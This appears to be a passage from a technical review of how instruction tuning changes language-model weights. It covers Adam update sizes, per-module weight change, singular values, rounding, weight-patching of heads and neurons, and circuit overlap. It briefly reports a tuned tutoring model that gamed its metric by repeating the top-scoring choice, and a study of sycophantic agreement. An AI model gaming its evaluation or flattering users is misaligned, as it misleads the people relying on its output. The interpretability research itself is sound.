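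If two weights have constant gradients of 0.001 and 0.000001, Adam with a learning rate of 0.000001 moves each by about 0.001 over a thousand steps. This lowers the loss by about 10⁻⁶ for the first weight and about 10⁻⁹ for the second. The two changes are equal by any measure of size, although the first lowers the loss a thousand times as much.

A weight can also barely move even though the loss is very sensitive to it. This happens when its gradient is large but flips sign from batch to batch, which keeps m, Adam's running average of the gradient, near zero. Under Adam, the distance a weight travels depends mainly on the learning rate, the number of steps and how consistently its gradients point the same way. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the training data.

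The size of a weight change is still some evidence of its importance. A matrix that didn't change can't carry the new behaviour, and a very uneven pattern of change is worth investigating. But if the MLP moved 1.5 times as far as attention, it isn't necessarily 1.5 times as important.

### Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest comparison by module. They copied weights between models and also plotted the relative change of each type of matrix, layer by layer. MLP matrices changed more on average than attention matrices, and the change was especially large in the gating weights. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B, and they provide the same plots for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

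Sun and colleagues used relative change, so the MLP's larger number of weights can't explain the result. The size of the base weights still could. In the uniform example, the MLP's relative change was double that of attention only because its weights started smaller. Sun and colleagues say the comparison isn't a causal test and treat it as support for their transplant experiments.

Wu, Yao and colleagues looked for concepts only in the down matrix. If the gate matrix also changed most in LLaMA and Mistral, their method did not examine the MLP weights that moved furthest.

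Other measurements cover more models but don't separate the modules. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (ICML 2026) compares eight configurations from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1/3.2, Mistral and Gemma-2 families. Tuning changed all of the 291 to 339 weight tensors in each model, so no developer in this sample froze the attention or MLP weights. Neither type can be ruled out as a carrier of the tuning changes for lack of movement.

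The changes were small, with a mean cosine similarity above 0.99 and a relative Frobenius distance below 0.13. These two results are nearly equivalent, since a distance of 0.13 with an unchanged norm gives a cosine of about 0.992.

Ordinary tuning moves the weights far less than the training that produced variants such as Qwen2.5-Coder. The paper describes these variants as independently trained and reports a cosine of only about 0.64 for them, which is a relative change of about 85 per cent if the norms match. Two large networks trained from separate random starting points would normally have a cosine near zero, so 0.64 looks more like long further training from a shared ancestor than full independence.

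The same paper also tests whether the differences are small enough to ignore, using a new program that saves graphics memory by sharing similar weights between variants of a model. Five of the eight configurations kept at least 94 per cent of their original quality on standard benchmarks, and the other three fell below that. Replacing some of one variant's weights with another's can do noticeable damage even when the two variants have nearly parallel weights.

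Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the gap between paired base and instruct models with a different ratio:

σ = Σ|W_base − W_instruct| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_instruct|)

The average σ was 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and below 0.03 for every reported pair. Because the denominator counts both models, σ is about half the mean change relative to the mean weight size, so a σ of 0.016 means an average change of about 3 per cent. The plotted example, the attention key matrix of the first block, also has a σ of 0.016. One matrix isn't enough to show whether attention as a whole moved more or less than the MLPs.

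They used this closeness to solve a practical problem. Further training of an instruct model on new data often made it worse, so they trained the base model instead and added the resulting update to the instruct model:

W_instruct + (W_base after training − W_base)

With 2,000 training examples, the average benchmark score of Qwen-3-4B was 68.0 before further training, 65.7 after direct training and 69.4 with the transferred update. For Llama-3.1-8B, the transferred update scored only slightly higher than direct training, at 56.2 against 56.0. The update works on a different model from the one it was learned on, which is consistent with the two models being close in weight space. But they clearly behave differently, and a shift of about 3 per cent in the average weight was enough to cause this.

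### Singular values and the attention output matrix

Two updates of the same size can change a matrix differently. One might strengthen directions the matrix already uses, while another might rotate them without changing their strengths. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, separated these effects by decomposing each attention and MLP matrix before and after tuning. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they compared with its instruction-tuned version and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model trained on long chains of reasoning written by a larger model.

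For each matrix, He and Cao divided every singular value in the tuned model by the corresponding one in the base model. In the instruct model these ratios were nearly uniform, so that one factor α described all types of matrix in all layers:

Σ_tuned ≈ α Σ_base

Only the smallest singular values departed from it noticeably. By this measure, instruction tuning treated attention and the MLPs alike.

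The input and output directions of each matrix did rotate, and in almost the same way. If U_tuned = U_base Q₁ and V_tuned = V_base Q₂, then Q₁ ≈ Q₂. He and Cao link the common scaling factor to a temperature-like effect, which makes a model's choices sharper or more even, and conclude that the rotations encode most of what the model learned. If they are right, comparing only the singular values would miss the most important part of the change.

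A small update would produce something very similar to both patterns whatever the model learned from it, although He and Cao present them as regularities of how tuning reshapes a model. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. If the leading singular values of W are 50, 40 and 30 and the largest in ΔW is 0.5, the three ratios must lie between about 0.98 and 1.02. A tail value of 0.5, however, could double or vanish. A small update can therefore account for near-uniform ratios with noise in the tail, provided that α is close to 1.

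Much the same applies to the matching rotations. When several singular values are nearly equal, W acts on those directions almost like a rotation followed by a single stretch, so a small update that mixes the input directions must mix the output directions by nearly the same angle. He and Cao's comparison model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not show matching rotations. But it was pretrained on different data from the maths model, so the two models' weights probably differ much more than they would from tuning alone. A better control would be a random update of the same size as the real one.

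The exception to the uniform scaling is harder to explain this way. In the model trained on chains of reasoning, the ratios for the attention output matrix W_O were consistently higher than those for every other type of matrix. He and Cao found this pattern in all the reasoning models they studied but not in the instruct models, and suggest that it can distinguish the two kinds.

Larger singular values in W_O should increase what attention adds to the residual stream without changing which tokens it attends to. A matching decrease in the value matrix W_V would cancel this effect, but W_V's singular values changed by the common factor. Heads in the reasoning models therefore probably produce somewhat larger outputs for the same input. This suggests that one kind of supervised tuning changed attention in a distinctive way, but He and Cao's ratios don't measure how much of the new reasoning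 ability depends on that change.

### A hybrid model with few attention layers

Some recent models use other kinds of layers besides attention and ordinary MLPs. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) tuned NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5 for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task over many steps. The model has 8 attention layers, 40 Mamba layers and 40 mixture-of-experts layers. A Mamba layer moves information between tokens, as attention does, but uses a running state instead of looking back at every earlier token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. Each token passes through 22 of a layer's 512 routed experts, plus shared experts that process every token.

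Sandha and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, the input projections of the Mamba layers and the shared experts. In the released model, the Mamba projections accounted for 52 per cent of the squared weight change, the shared experts for 43 per cent and attention for 6 per cent (figures are rounded).

Attention accounted for 6 per cent of the total change and makes up 9 per cent of the layers. Its share per layer was about 0.7 per cent of the total, compared with 1.3 per cent for Mamba and 1.1 per cent for the shared experts. The routed experts contributed nothing because they weren't trained. Mamba and attention, which move information between tokens rather than transforming it at each token, together accounted for 57 per cent of the change. This doesn't support a general rule that MLPs change most, though the choice of which matrices to train largely determined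 the split.

The shares also depend on how the computer stores the weights. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can only store values spaced roughly 0.4 to 0.8 per cent apart. In the update that Sandha and colleagues trained, the median change was 1.5 per cent of the gap between neighbouring values. Rounding therefore erased most of the changes, leaving only 2.6 per cent of the trained entries different from the base model. The rounded update had about a third of the trained update's norm and a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with it.

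NVIDIA also publishes a low-precision version of the model, which stores the attention and Mamba weights in 8 bits and the experts in 4. Because rounding is coarser in this version, storing the same update in it would remove 93 per cent of the update's norm and leave the shared experts unchanged. For their own low-precision release, Sandha and colleagues therefore kept the shared experts frozen and trained the latent projections, a different set of matrices in the mixture-of-experts layers. They also quadrupled the learning rate for the 8-bit weights.

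| Module | Update before rounding (%) | 16-bit release (%) | Same update in low precision (%) | Low-precision release (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| Mamba projections | 58 | 52 | 80 | 78 |
| Shared experts | 36 | 43 | 0 | not trained |
| Latent projections | not trained | not trained | not trained | 10 |

The shares for the two releases come from Sandha and colleagues, and the other shares come from squaring the norms they report. With identical training, attention's share of the change is 6 per cent in one format and 20 per cent in the other. Rounding can determine the answer for very small updates, but it matters less for ordinary instruct models, whose weights typically move by several rounding steps.

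One control by Sandha and colleagues also tests how much we can learn from the size of an update. They had computed the training loss on the rounded weights, so that training accounted for the rounding. For the control, they trained a standard LoRA correction on the same data, in the same order and with the same learning rate, but rounded it only at the end. The two updates were almost indistinguishable by the usual measures. After rounding, both had a relative change of 0.0031 per cent, kept 34 per cent of their norm, and had a cosine of 0.26 with their trained direction.

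On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model must complete in a computer terminal, the first model averaged 69.1 per cent over four runs and the control 63.5. The base model averaged 63.3 in the same test set-up. The gap between the two tuned models is about five tasks, and their training also differed in how it imitated the low-precision arithmetic of the attention layers. Even so, updates of the same size and nearly the same geometry clearly improved the first model and barely improved the control.

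### A change in the output layer

An update can also be mostly outside the attention and MLP modules. After the last block, the output projection matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this matrix has about 525 million weights, as many as 2.4 blocks. The output projection and embedding matrices together hold about 13 per cent of the model's weights, and a comparison of attention with MLPs leaves both out.

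Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tried to improve how well a language model adapts its teaching to different students. Each answer was a sequence of five activities with five teaching choices in each, and their metric scored each choice separately and averaged the scores. They used LoRA to train an open model on corrected versions of the weakest answers. On those cases the metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which answers came from the tuned model, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

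The tuned model had learned to repeat the best-scoring choice throughout the sequence. Since the metric ignored the order of activities, repetition gave the highest possible score. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz examined the weights and traced the correction to the output projection, where the model had memorised strings from its training data.

A change in the output projection makes sense for this kind of learning. The projection can make certain tokens more likely whenever the final vector looks a certain way, but it can't make the model gather different information from the prompt. Changing it is therefore enough to reproduce a fixed pattern of answers, but not to learn how to adapt to a student. This case involves one narrow training task, so it doesn't show that general instruction tuning works the same way. But comparing only the attention and MLP updates would have missed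 the main change, which was in the output projection.

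## Copying tuned heads and neurons into the base model

In experiments published in April 2026, Sun and colleagues copied the tuned weights of attention heads and MLP neurons into the base model and measured how much of the tuned model's response to an instruction returned. This tested whether the weights were sufficient to produce the response, which the size of an update doesn't show. In Llama models, early MLP neurons restored much of the response. Heads in the middle layers restored little, even though disabling them stopped the tuned model from following the instruction.

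They propose that the neurons' new weights create an internal signal for the instruction and the heads pass it on. The evidence about the neurons is fairly strong. The evidence that tuning changed little in the heads is weaker, because the experiment copied only part of each head.

### Scoring a single component

The instructions come from IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check. Sun and colleagues used six of its tasks: answering entirely in capital letters, avoiding commas, adding a title in double angular brackets, putting the answer in quotation marks, dividing it into sections, and highlighting a given number of sections. The capital letters task is their main example, and Llama-3.2-3B is their main model.

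Copying one neuron will rarely turn ordinary text into capitals, so checking the output after each copy would usually show nothing. Sun and colleagues needed a finer measure and took it from the tuned model's residual stream. For each task they ran the tuned model on more than 400 pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without it, and averaged the difference at a fixed token position:

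v = average over pairs of [ z(with instruction) − z(without instruction) ]

Here z is the residual stream at some layer. The two prompts in a pair have the same topic, so the topic cancels and v is roughly what the instruction adds.

They computed v at every layer and added each version to the base model's residual stream, scaled to match the tuned model's average along that direction. They then took measurements at the layer where this worked best, which was layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B. With v added there, the base models came close to the tuned models' accuracy on all six tasks, and the 3B base model did slightly better than its tuned version at adding titles and avoiding commas.

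The score F(M) is the similarity between v and the residual stream of model M at the chosen layer. For a component c, weight patching then gives

restored fraction = [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

If the similarity is 0.1 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.2 after the copy, the copied component has closed a fifth of the gap.

Sun and colleagues also used the same score for activation patching. They ran both models on the same prompt and inserted a component's output from the tuned model into the base model's run. Unlike the component's weights, that output includes the effects of tuning on earlier components. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief (2025) raises a similar objection to using activation patching to find where a model stores newly learned facts. Replacing part of the residual stream overrides the information already in it, so Nief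 instead copies selected tuned weights into the pretrained model.

### The weights of a head and a neuron

Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights, which are its slices of the gate, up and down matrices. For a head, they copied the query and output matrices but not the key and value matrices, because three heads share each set of keys and values in Llama-3.2-3B.

The two kinds of component differ greatly in number and size. For Llama-3.2-3B, the model's dimensions give these counts:

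| | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the model | 672 | 229,376 |
| Matrices copied | query, output | gate, up, down |
| Weights copied per component | 786,432 | 9,216 |
| Components in the top 5% | 34 | 11,469 |
| Weights in the top 5% (millions) | 26 | 106 |

Testing every neuron separately took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model, so for most of the neuron analysis Sun and colleagues estimated the effect with a gradient:

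estimated fraction ≈ [ Σ ΔW × ∂F/∂W ] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

The sum covers the component's weights, and the gradient comes from the base model. Computing the estimates takes 5 to 28 seconds for a whole model. The estimates matched the exact tests on about two-thirds of the top 20 heads. For the top 1,000 neurons, they matched on 80 per cent in the 3B model but only 53 per cent in the 8B model and 49 per cent in the 13B model.

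The exact list of important neurons in the larger models is therefore uncertain. The main result doesn't depend on that list, because the restoration experiments copied the selected neurons' actual tuned weights into the base model and tested the effect. If neurons chosen with a rough ranking restore the behaviour, neurons chosen with a better one should restore it at least as well.

### Early neurons and middle heads

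On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave its highest scores to heads in the middle layers and to nearby neurons, while weight patching gave its highest scores to neurons in the early layers. The two methods' lists had few neurons or heads in common. Both larger Llama models also showed this separation.

Sun and colleagues then disabled the top-ranked components in the tuned model and, separately, copied their tuned weights into the base model. They started with components before the layer where they measured v.

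Disabling a few of the heads that activation patching had ranked highest sharply reduced the tuned model's accuracy, but copying those heads' weights into the base model restored little of the behaviour. Disabling the early neurons that weight patching had selected made the tuned model fail, and copying their weights into the base model restored much more of the behaviour. In the printed examples, the base model ignored the request for capitals when given the weights of components chosen by activation patching, but followed it when given those chosen by weight patching, particularly the neurons.

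This contrast partly reflects how Sun and colleagues chose the components. They selected heads whose outputs restore the behaviour and neurons whose weights restore it, then tested both by copying weights. Their comparison across all six tasks includes a fairer test, in which heads are also selected by weight patching, and uses random sets of components as a control. They again report that heads mattered mainly when disabled, while copying neurons also restored the behaviour.

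No single early neuron accounts for much. As Sun and colleagues disabled more of the selected neurons, accuracy collapsed suddenly instead of falling steadily. The neurons seem to work as a group, which is a problem for any method that scores them individually. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) raises a broader problem, arguing that patching methods implicitly assume linear effects. It finds that models form a representation of the task in their early layers, and that this representation selects which pathways solve the task in later layers. That broadly fits the account of early neurons as a source, but the representations interact non-linearly with the rest of the model. Fractions measured for single components may therefore not add up to the effect of the group.

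The particular neurons and heads also mostly differ between tasks, although their general pattern recurs. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one task and tested the base model on all six tasks, the largest recovery was usually on the task those neurons were chosen for. Tuning therefore doesn't seem to have stored a general ability to follow instructions in one small set of neurons.

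Sun and colleagues also ranked neurons using the changes in only one MLP matrix at a time. The gate and up matrices each reproduced a good part of the full ranking, while the down matrix did much worse. Selecting neurons by gate and up together gave the best restoration. This suggests that tuning mostly changed when these neurons fire and had less effect on what they output. The up matrix alone also worked better than the gate matrix alone, although the gate weights had changed especially much during tuning.

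### Late neurons and the output

Components after the chosen layer can't affect it, so similarity to v isn't a meaningful score for them. Sun and colleagues instead measured how close the patched model's next-token probabilities came to the tuned model's.

Heads again restored little of the behaviour. Late neurons restored much of it, and it broke down quickly when they were disabled. Their effects were closer to additive than those of the early neurons, and their writing weights were easier to interpret. When Sun and colleagues projected those weights onto the vocabulary, the resulting words fitted the task. For the capital-letters task, for example, they were related to capitalisation. Sun and colleagues conclude that late neurons turn the signal into text.

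However, their steering experiment limits what we can conclude from this about tuning. When they added v to the base model, whose later layers still had their original weights, it followed the instructions about as well as the tuned model. The added signal was no stronger than the tuned model's own average. Pretraining had evidently already given the later layers most of what they needed to act on the signal, and tuning mainly had to produce that signal.

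The late neurons' new weights could still help when the signal is weak. The base model receives the same instruction, so it presumably has a faint version of the signal, which late neurons that respond more strongly could amplify. That would explain why copying them alone restores so much. Putting only the late neurons' base weights back into the tuned model would test whether their change was necessary. If the steering result applies here, the model should lose little.

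### Tracing back from the heads

If early neurons feed the middle heads, weight patching should select the neurons that feed the important heads. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads with the highest activation-patching scores. For each head, they used a gradient to find which change in its input would most increase the similarity to v. They then ranked the earlier neurons by how far their weight changes pushed the input in that direction.

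The table gives the overlap between these neurons and the ones selected directly by weight patching, averaged over the 20 heads.

| Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.411 |
| Multiple sections | 0.264 | 0.348 | 0.342 |
| Highlighted sections | 0.305 | 0.205 | 0.287 |
| Title | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.393 |
| No commas | 0.246 | 0.387 | 0.355 |
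| Quotation marks | 0.476 | 0.375 | 0.405 |
| Average | 0.353 | 0.342 | 0.365 |

For the best-matching head, the average over tasks was above 0.5 in all three models. Using the top 5,000 neurons hardly changed the results. Two random sets of that size would overlap by only a few per cent, so chance can't explain an average overlap of about 0.35.

The calculation itself could explain part of the overlap. Both rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same similarity score, and tracing differs mainly in measuring the effect at a head's input. Neurons with large, useful changes should therefore rank highly when traced from almost any head between them and the chosen layer. Tracing back from 20 random heads in the same layers would show how much of the overlap is specific to the important heads. Without that comparison, the overlap is consistent with a path from early neurons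 to these heads but doesn't establish that the path exists.

### Why attention can shift when the change is in an MLP

Sun and colleagues also measured which parts of the prompt the critical heads attend to. For the top ten heads, they compared the average attention per token on the instruction with the average on the rest of the prompt. In all three Llama models, these heads weighted the instruction over the rest of the prompt much more strongly after tuning than they did in the base model, and much more strongly than random heads did in the tuned model.

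The copying experiments suggest that these patterns arise as in the earlier example with "Translate" and "river", where tuned early neurons mark the instruction and middle heads, whose own weights have hardly changed, read more from the marked tokens. Without those experiments, the patterns might suggest that tuning had rewritten the heads.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tests how much of a tuned behaviour attention patterns can transmit. It compares how far base and tuned versions of Tulu and OLMo, two openly released model families, follow a cue in the prompt. The experiment recorded both versions' attention patterns on the same prompts, then reran one version with the other's patterns in selected layers. Swapping the patterns in a band of middle layers moved the behaviour about 72% of the way towards the other version in Tulu and 61% in OLMo. Answers to questions without a cue stayed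 correct.

The Tulu result failed the specificity test that the researchers had set in advance, because two random sets of layers outside the band transferred just as much (0.63 to 0.74). Both sets contained layer 17, which the paper calls a writer layer. In both families, sets that avoided the relevant layers transferred little or moved the behaviour in the opposite direction.

Copying these attention patterns accounted for most of a behavioural difference, while copying the tuned heads' weights restored little in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The models and behaviours differ, but the two results need not conflict, because a copied attention pattern includes the effects of earlier modules.

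Changing attention alone can also improve how well a model follows instructions. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that changes no weights but adds a fixed bias to every head's scores for the instruction tokens while the model runs. If a head gives 20 per cent of its attention to the instruction, a bias of log 4 raises that to 50 per cent. Marking the instruction more strongly could plausibly have a similar effect through existing heads. Pandere and colleagues likewise conclude that tuning preserves the circuit that handles prompts contradicting a model's stored knowledge, instead of rebuilding it.

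But Sun and colleagues haven't shown that early neurons cause the shift in attention. They compared complete base and tuned models, in which the heads' own weights differ too. Their supplement says they chose the heads for this comparison by weight patching, so copying the heads' query and output weights had some effect on the score. The new query weights could account for part of the extra attention. The missing experiment is to copy only the early neurons into the base model and measure the attention patterns of its unchanged heads. If those heads attend more to the instruction, the MLP explanation is right for these tasks.

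### Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2

Sun and colleagues repeated the tests of disabling and restoring components on Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma2-2B. They again report that all three tuned models depended on both heads and neurons, but that copying neurons into the base model restored the behaviour much better than copying heads did.

This makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to Llama. However, these tests used only the capital-letters task and ranked components across all layers together. They therefore support the contrast between neurons and heads, but they can't show that the signal starts in early neurons, passes through middle heads and reaches late neurons. The evidence for that order comes from the three Llama models.

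### Did the heads have a fair test?

A head is much larger than a neuron, so copying a few dozen heads can be a fair comparison with copying thousands of neurons. The 2,000 early neurons that Sun and colleagues moved between tasks contain about as many weights as 23 heads. The comparisons that used equal percentages of heads and neurons are less balanced, because at 5 per cent, copying the neurons adds four times as many tuned weights to the base model as copying the heads. A test with equal numbers of weights would be easy to run and would remove this advantage.

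Leaving out the keys and values is a more serious problem. They make up a quarter of the attention weights in Llama-3.2-3B, and the query and key matrices work as a pair. If tuning changed both so that a head's queries matched the keys of instruction words, copying the new queries without the new keys could restore nothing, or even make the match worse. Copying a new output matrix without the new values could fail in the same way. Wu and colleagues' claim about attention concerns these query-key pairs, so the weak recovery from copying heads doesn't refute it.

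Copying whole groups of heads together with their shared keys and values would avoid the problem. This would no longer test single heads, but comparing attention with MLPs doesn't require that. One could even copy all the attention weights in a layer and compare the result with copying an equal number of MLP weights.

A head may also have learned to respond to a signal that only the tuned neurons produce, in which case its new weights would do nothing in the base model. One could test this by restoring the neurons first, then adding the heads and measuring how much more of the behaviour returned. Sun and colleagues restored the top heads and neurons from both rankings together, so one can't tell from the combined total how much the heads added.

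Because v comes from the tuned model, the score measures how far a component moves the base model towards the tuned model's internal state. It would give no credit to a change that produced capitals in some other way. Sun and colleagues checked the rankings on Llama-3.1-8B with a score based on next-token probabilities and found nearly the same components, but that score also measures closeness to the tuned model. IFEval is a better safeguard because a program checks the finished text. It shows that the selected neurons restore the behaviour, but not whether the score missed other components that would also have worked.

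Sun and colleagues also used the component scores to merge models, which gives the scores some outside support. They combined versions of Llama-2-13B tuned for instructions, code and maths, giving each model more weight in the heads and neurons where it scored highest. Merging the instruction and code models this way gave an IFEval accuracy of 54.0 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for a plain average. The scores are evidently useful, but the instruction model alone reached only 35.5 per cent, so preserving its important components can't fully explain the gain. Because the method weighted heads and neurons together, the result also doesn't show how much each contributed.

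The choice of tasks limits the conclusion most. Sun and colleagues kept these six because the method for finding v worked on them, and dropped the rest of IFEval because the directions were too weak. Selecting tasks this way favours those where a compact early signal is likely to exist, and is more likely to exclude instructions that tuning handles in a more scattered way, perhaps through many heads. The six remaining tasks all concern the form of an answer, such as its punctuation or layout. The main example, capital letters, is also favourable because it had the highest overlap between traced and patched neurons in every Llama model. A request to compare two documents or to use only the facts in a passage depends much more on what information the model takes from which parts of the text, so the balance between heads and neurons could be different.

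## Whether tuning creates new attention heads or adjusts old ones

Sun and colleagues found heads that a tuned model needs, but copying those heads' tuned weights into the base model restored little of the tuned behaviour. That would make sense if the heads already did much the same job before tuning. Researchers have checked this for several behaviours by ranking the heads of a base model and of its tuned version by their effect on each behaviour. Mostly the same heads rank highest in both, though tuning often strengthens or weakens their effects.

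A head's effect can change while its weights stay the same, as in the earlier example with "Translate" and "river". The rankings below are based on head outputs, connections between components or, in one case, attention patterns. They can show that a tuned model still uses a head, but not that the head's own weights carry the new behaviour.

### Head activity early in training

An early attempt to watch heads during tuning came from Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*. They tuned Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OPT-6.7B on sets of maths, coding and reasoning problems. They chose not to compare weights, because earlier work had found the changes small and because single weights are hard to interpret. Instead they gave each head an activation level:

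activation level = average over examples of Σ Aᵢⱼ × ∂loss/∂Aᵢⱼ

Here A is the head's attention pattern, so a head scores highly if it attends strongly to some tokens and the loss is sensitive to that attention.

In the base models a few heads dominated, and tuning spread the activity more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all heads are equally active and approaches 1 when one head has all the activity, fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT. Much of the change in activation came within the first training steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning raises activity across the heads, and that changing a few parameters is enough to do it.

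Both conclusions go further than the measurements. The Gini coefficient would stay the same if every head's activation level doubled, so a fall in it shows that activation is spread more evenly across heads, not that it is higher. Because the training updated all the weights, the rapid change shows that a few training steps are enough, not that changing a few parameters is enough. The speed suggests that tuning draws on existing heads, since building a new one would presumably take longer. But A and the gradient also depend on other modules, so this doesn't show that the heads' own weights changed.

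### Prompts that contradict stored facts

Later researchers compared whole circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that tuning strengthened a model's existing circuit for tracking entities in a text. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that tuning on arithmetic kept the important components but changed the connections between them. Pandere and colleagues asked which of these changes occurs in the heads that determine whether a model follows the prompt or a stored fact when the two disagree.

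Base and instruct models were given prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can follow the prompt and answer "basketball", or answer from what it learned in pretraining. Earlier work had traced this choice to a few attention heads in the later layers. Context heads push towards the prompt's answer and memory heads towards the stored one, and the most influential heads often do both.

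The main method ranks heads by their influence on the difference between two logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens:

D = logit(prompt's answer) − logit(stored answer)

A head's score is the gradient of D with respect to its output, so it is high if a small change in the output would help to tip the model from one answer to the other. Edge attribution makes a similar estimate for each of the 87,000 to 390,000 connections between components. To see which way a head pushes, Pandere and colleagues also computed

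S = (c − m) / (|c| + |m|)

where c is its push towards the prompt's answer and m its push towards the stored one. S is 1 for a pure context head and −1 for a pure memory head. The other two methods intervene in the model. Path patching replaces what a head sends towards the output with its contribution from a run on a different prompt, here one that states the true answer. Ablation amplifies or suppresses the top heads and counts how often the model still follows the prompt.

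| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model follows a one-line false claim (%) | 67.5 | 64.5 | 87.0 |
| Tuned model does (%) | 26.3 | 22.0 | 36.9 |
| Base model follows a longer false passage (%) | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Tuned model does (%) | 95.4 | 87.8 | 99.2 |
| Context heads in both top tens | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Memory heads in both top tens | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average head overlap | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
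| Connections in both top fifties | 38 | 28 | 35 |
| Connection overlap | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with eight heads in common contain 12 different heads, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count anything above 0.6 as high and anything below 0.3 as low. Qwen's overlap is just above 0.6, but the overlap for its memory heads alone would not count as high. Two random lists of ten from Llama-3.2-3B's 672 heads would usually have no heads in common, so even seven shared heads is far more than expected by chance.

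The connections are less stable than the heads, as Wang and colleagues had found for arithmetic, but their apparent stability depends on how many are counted. The overlap is 0.67 in all three families for the top ten connections, and between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top thousand. Counting the top fifty makes Llama look clearly more stable than Qwen.

Suppressing the top five context heads made the base models follow the prompt 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing five random late heads made almost no difference on average. In the tuned models the drop was only 10 to 34 points, but they followed the prompt much less often to begin with. As a share of each model's starting rate, the drops before and after tuning were similar, at 46 and 38 per cent in Llama, 64 and 55 in Qwen, and 95 and 92 in Gemma. This is probably the study's best evidence that these heads serve the same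 function after tuning.

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning "gates" the circuit rather than rewiring it, meaning that it changes how much the same heads contribute. Their other term for this, "reweighted", refers to the heads' influence, not their weight matrices, which they did not compare. Under their rule, a change also counts as gating whenever the top heads stay the same and the behaviour changes a lot. If tuning altered only a few late MLPs so that they favoured stored facts, the model would follow false claims less often, but the same heads could still rank highest, and the change would then be classed as gating.

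It is also unclear whether the heads' contributions changed enough to explain the behaviour. The average change in S, which ranges from −1 to 1, was −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046 in the three families, and the positive value is a shift *towards* the prompt. S is a ratio, so it would not change if a head's effects in both directions doubled. Even so, the changes in S do not explain the drop of 41 to 50 points in how often the models follow a false claim.

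That drop is surprising, since instruction tuning should make a model follow its user more. The difference nearly vanishes when a longer passage makes the same claim, so Pandere and colleagues suggest that tuned models have become less likely to accept bare assertions but still accept well-written falsehoods. However, the longer passages also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question, so repetition or format may matter as much as the apparent evidence. The prompts also lacked the chat markers that instruct models normally receive, and the models may behave differently with them.

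Of the heads that ranked highly in both versions, 81 to 100 per cent were in the upper half of the network. Pandere and colleagues contrast this with Wu and colleagues' finding that early heads shifted towards instruction verbs. The two results are compatible, since changes to early weights can alter the inputs to late heads.

### Sycophancy and anchoring

In another case, the early heads changed more than the late ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies why models agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and compares the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It identifies an early and a late group of heads that retrieve opinions and answers. Both groups already exist in the base model, which shares seven of its ten strongest early heads and nine of its ten strongest late heads with the instruct model.

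The late heads' effects barely changed. The ten strongest had an average effect, measured as a normalised difference in logits, of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the tuned model. For the early heads, the average more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. Part of that increase could come from choosing heads that were strong after tuning, which favours heads that happened to grow, but selection can't easily explain all of it. A regression of the early heads' tuned effects on their base effects has a slope of 1.33 and a correlation of 0.68. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spreads, so the effects varied about twice as much after tuning.

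These figures again measure effects on the output, so a stronger signal reaching the early heads could explain the increase, though fewer modules come before an early head to supply that signal. The result doesn't fit a general rule that tuning adjusts late heads. Which heads gain influence seems to depend on the behaviour, even within the same family.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a baseline for judging overlaps like these. It studies anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it. The experiment ranked connections in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, and compared the top 5 per cent before and after tuning. The two versions of each model shared many connections, only slightly fewer than a single model shared between prompts with a low number and prompts with a high one. A connection's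 rank can change because of the weights at either end of it or elsewhere, so the comparison does not show which weights were responsible.

### Heads that represent a task

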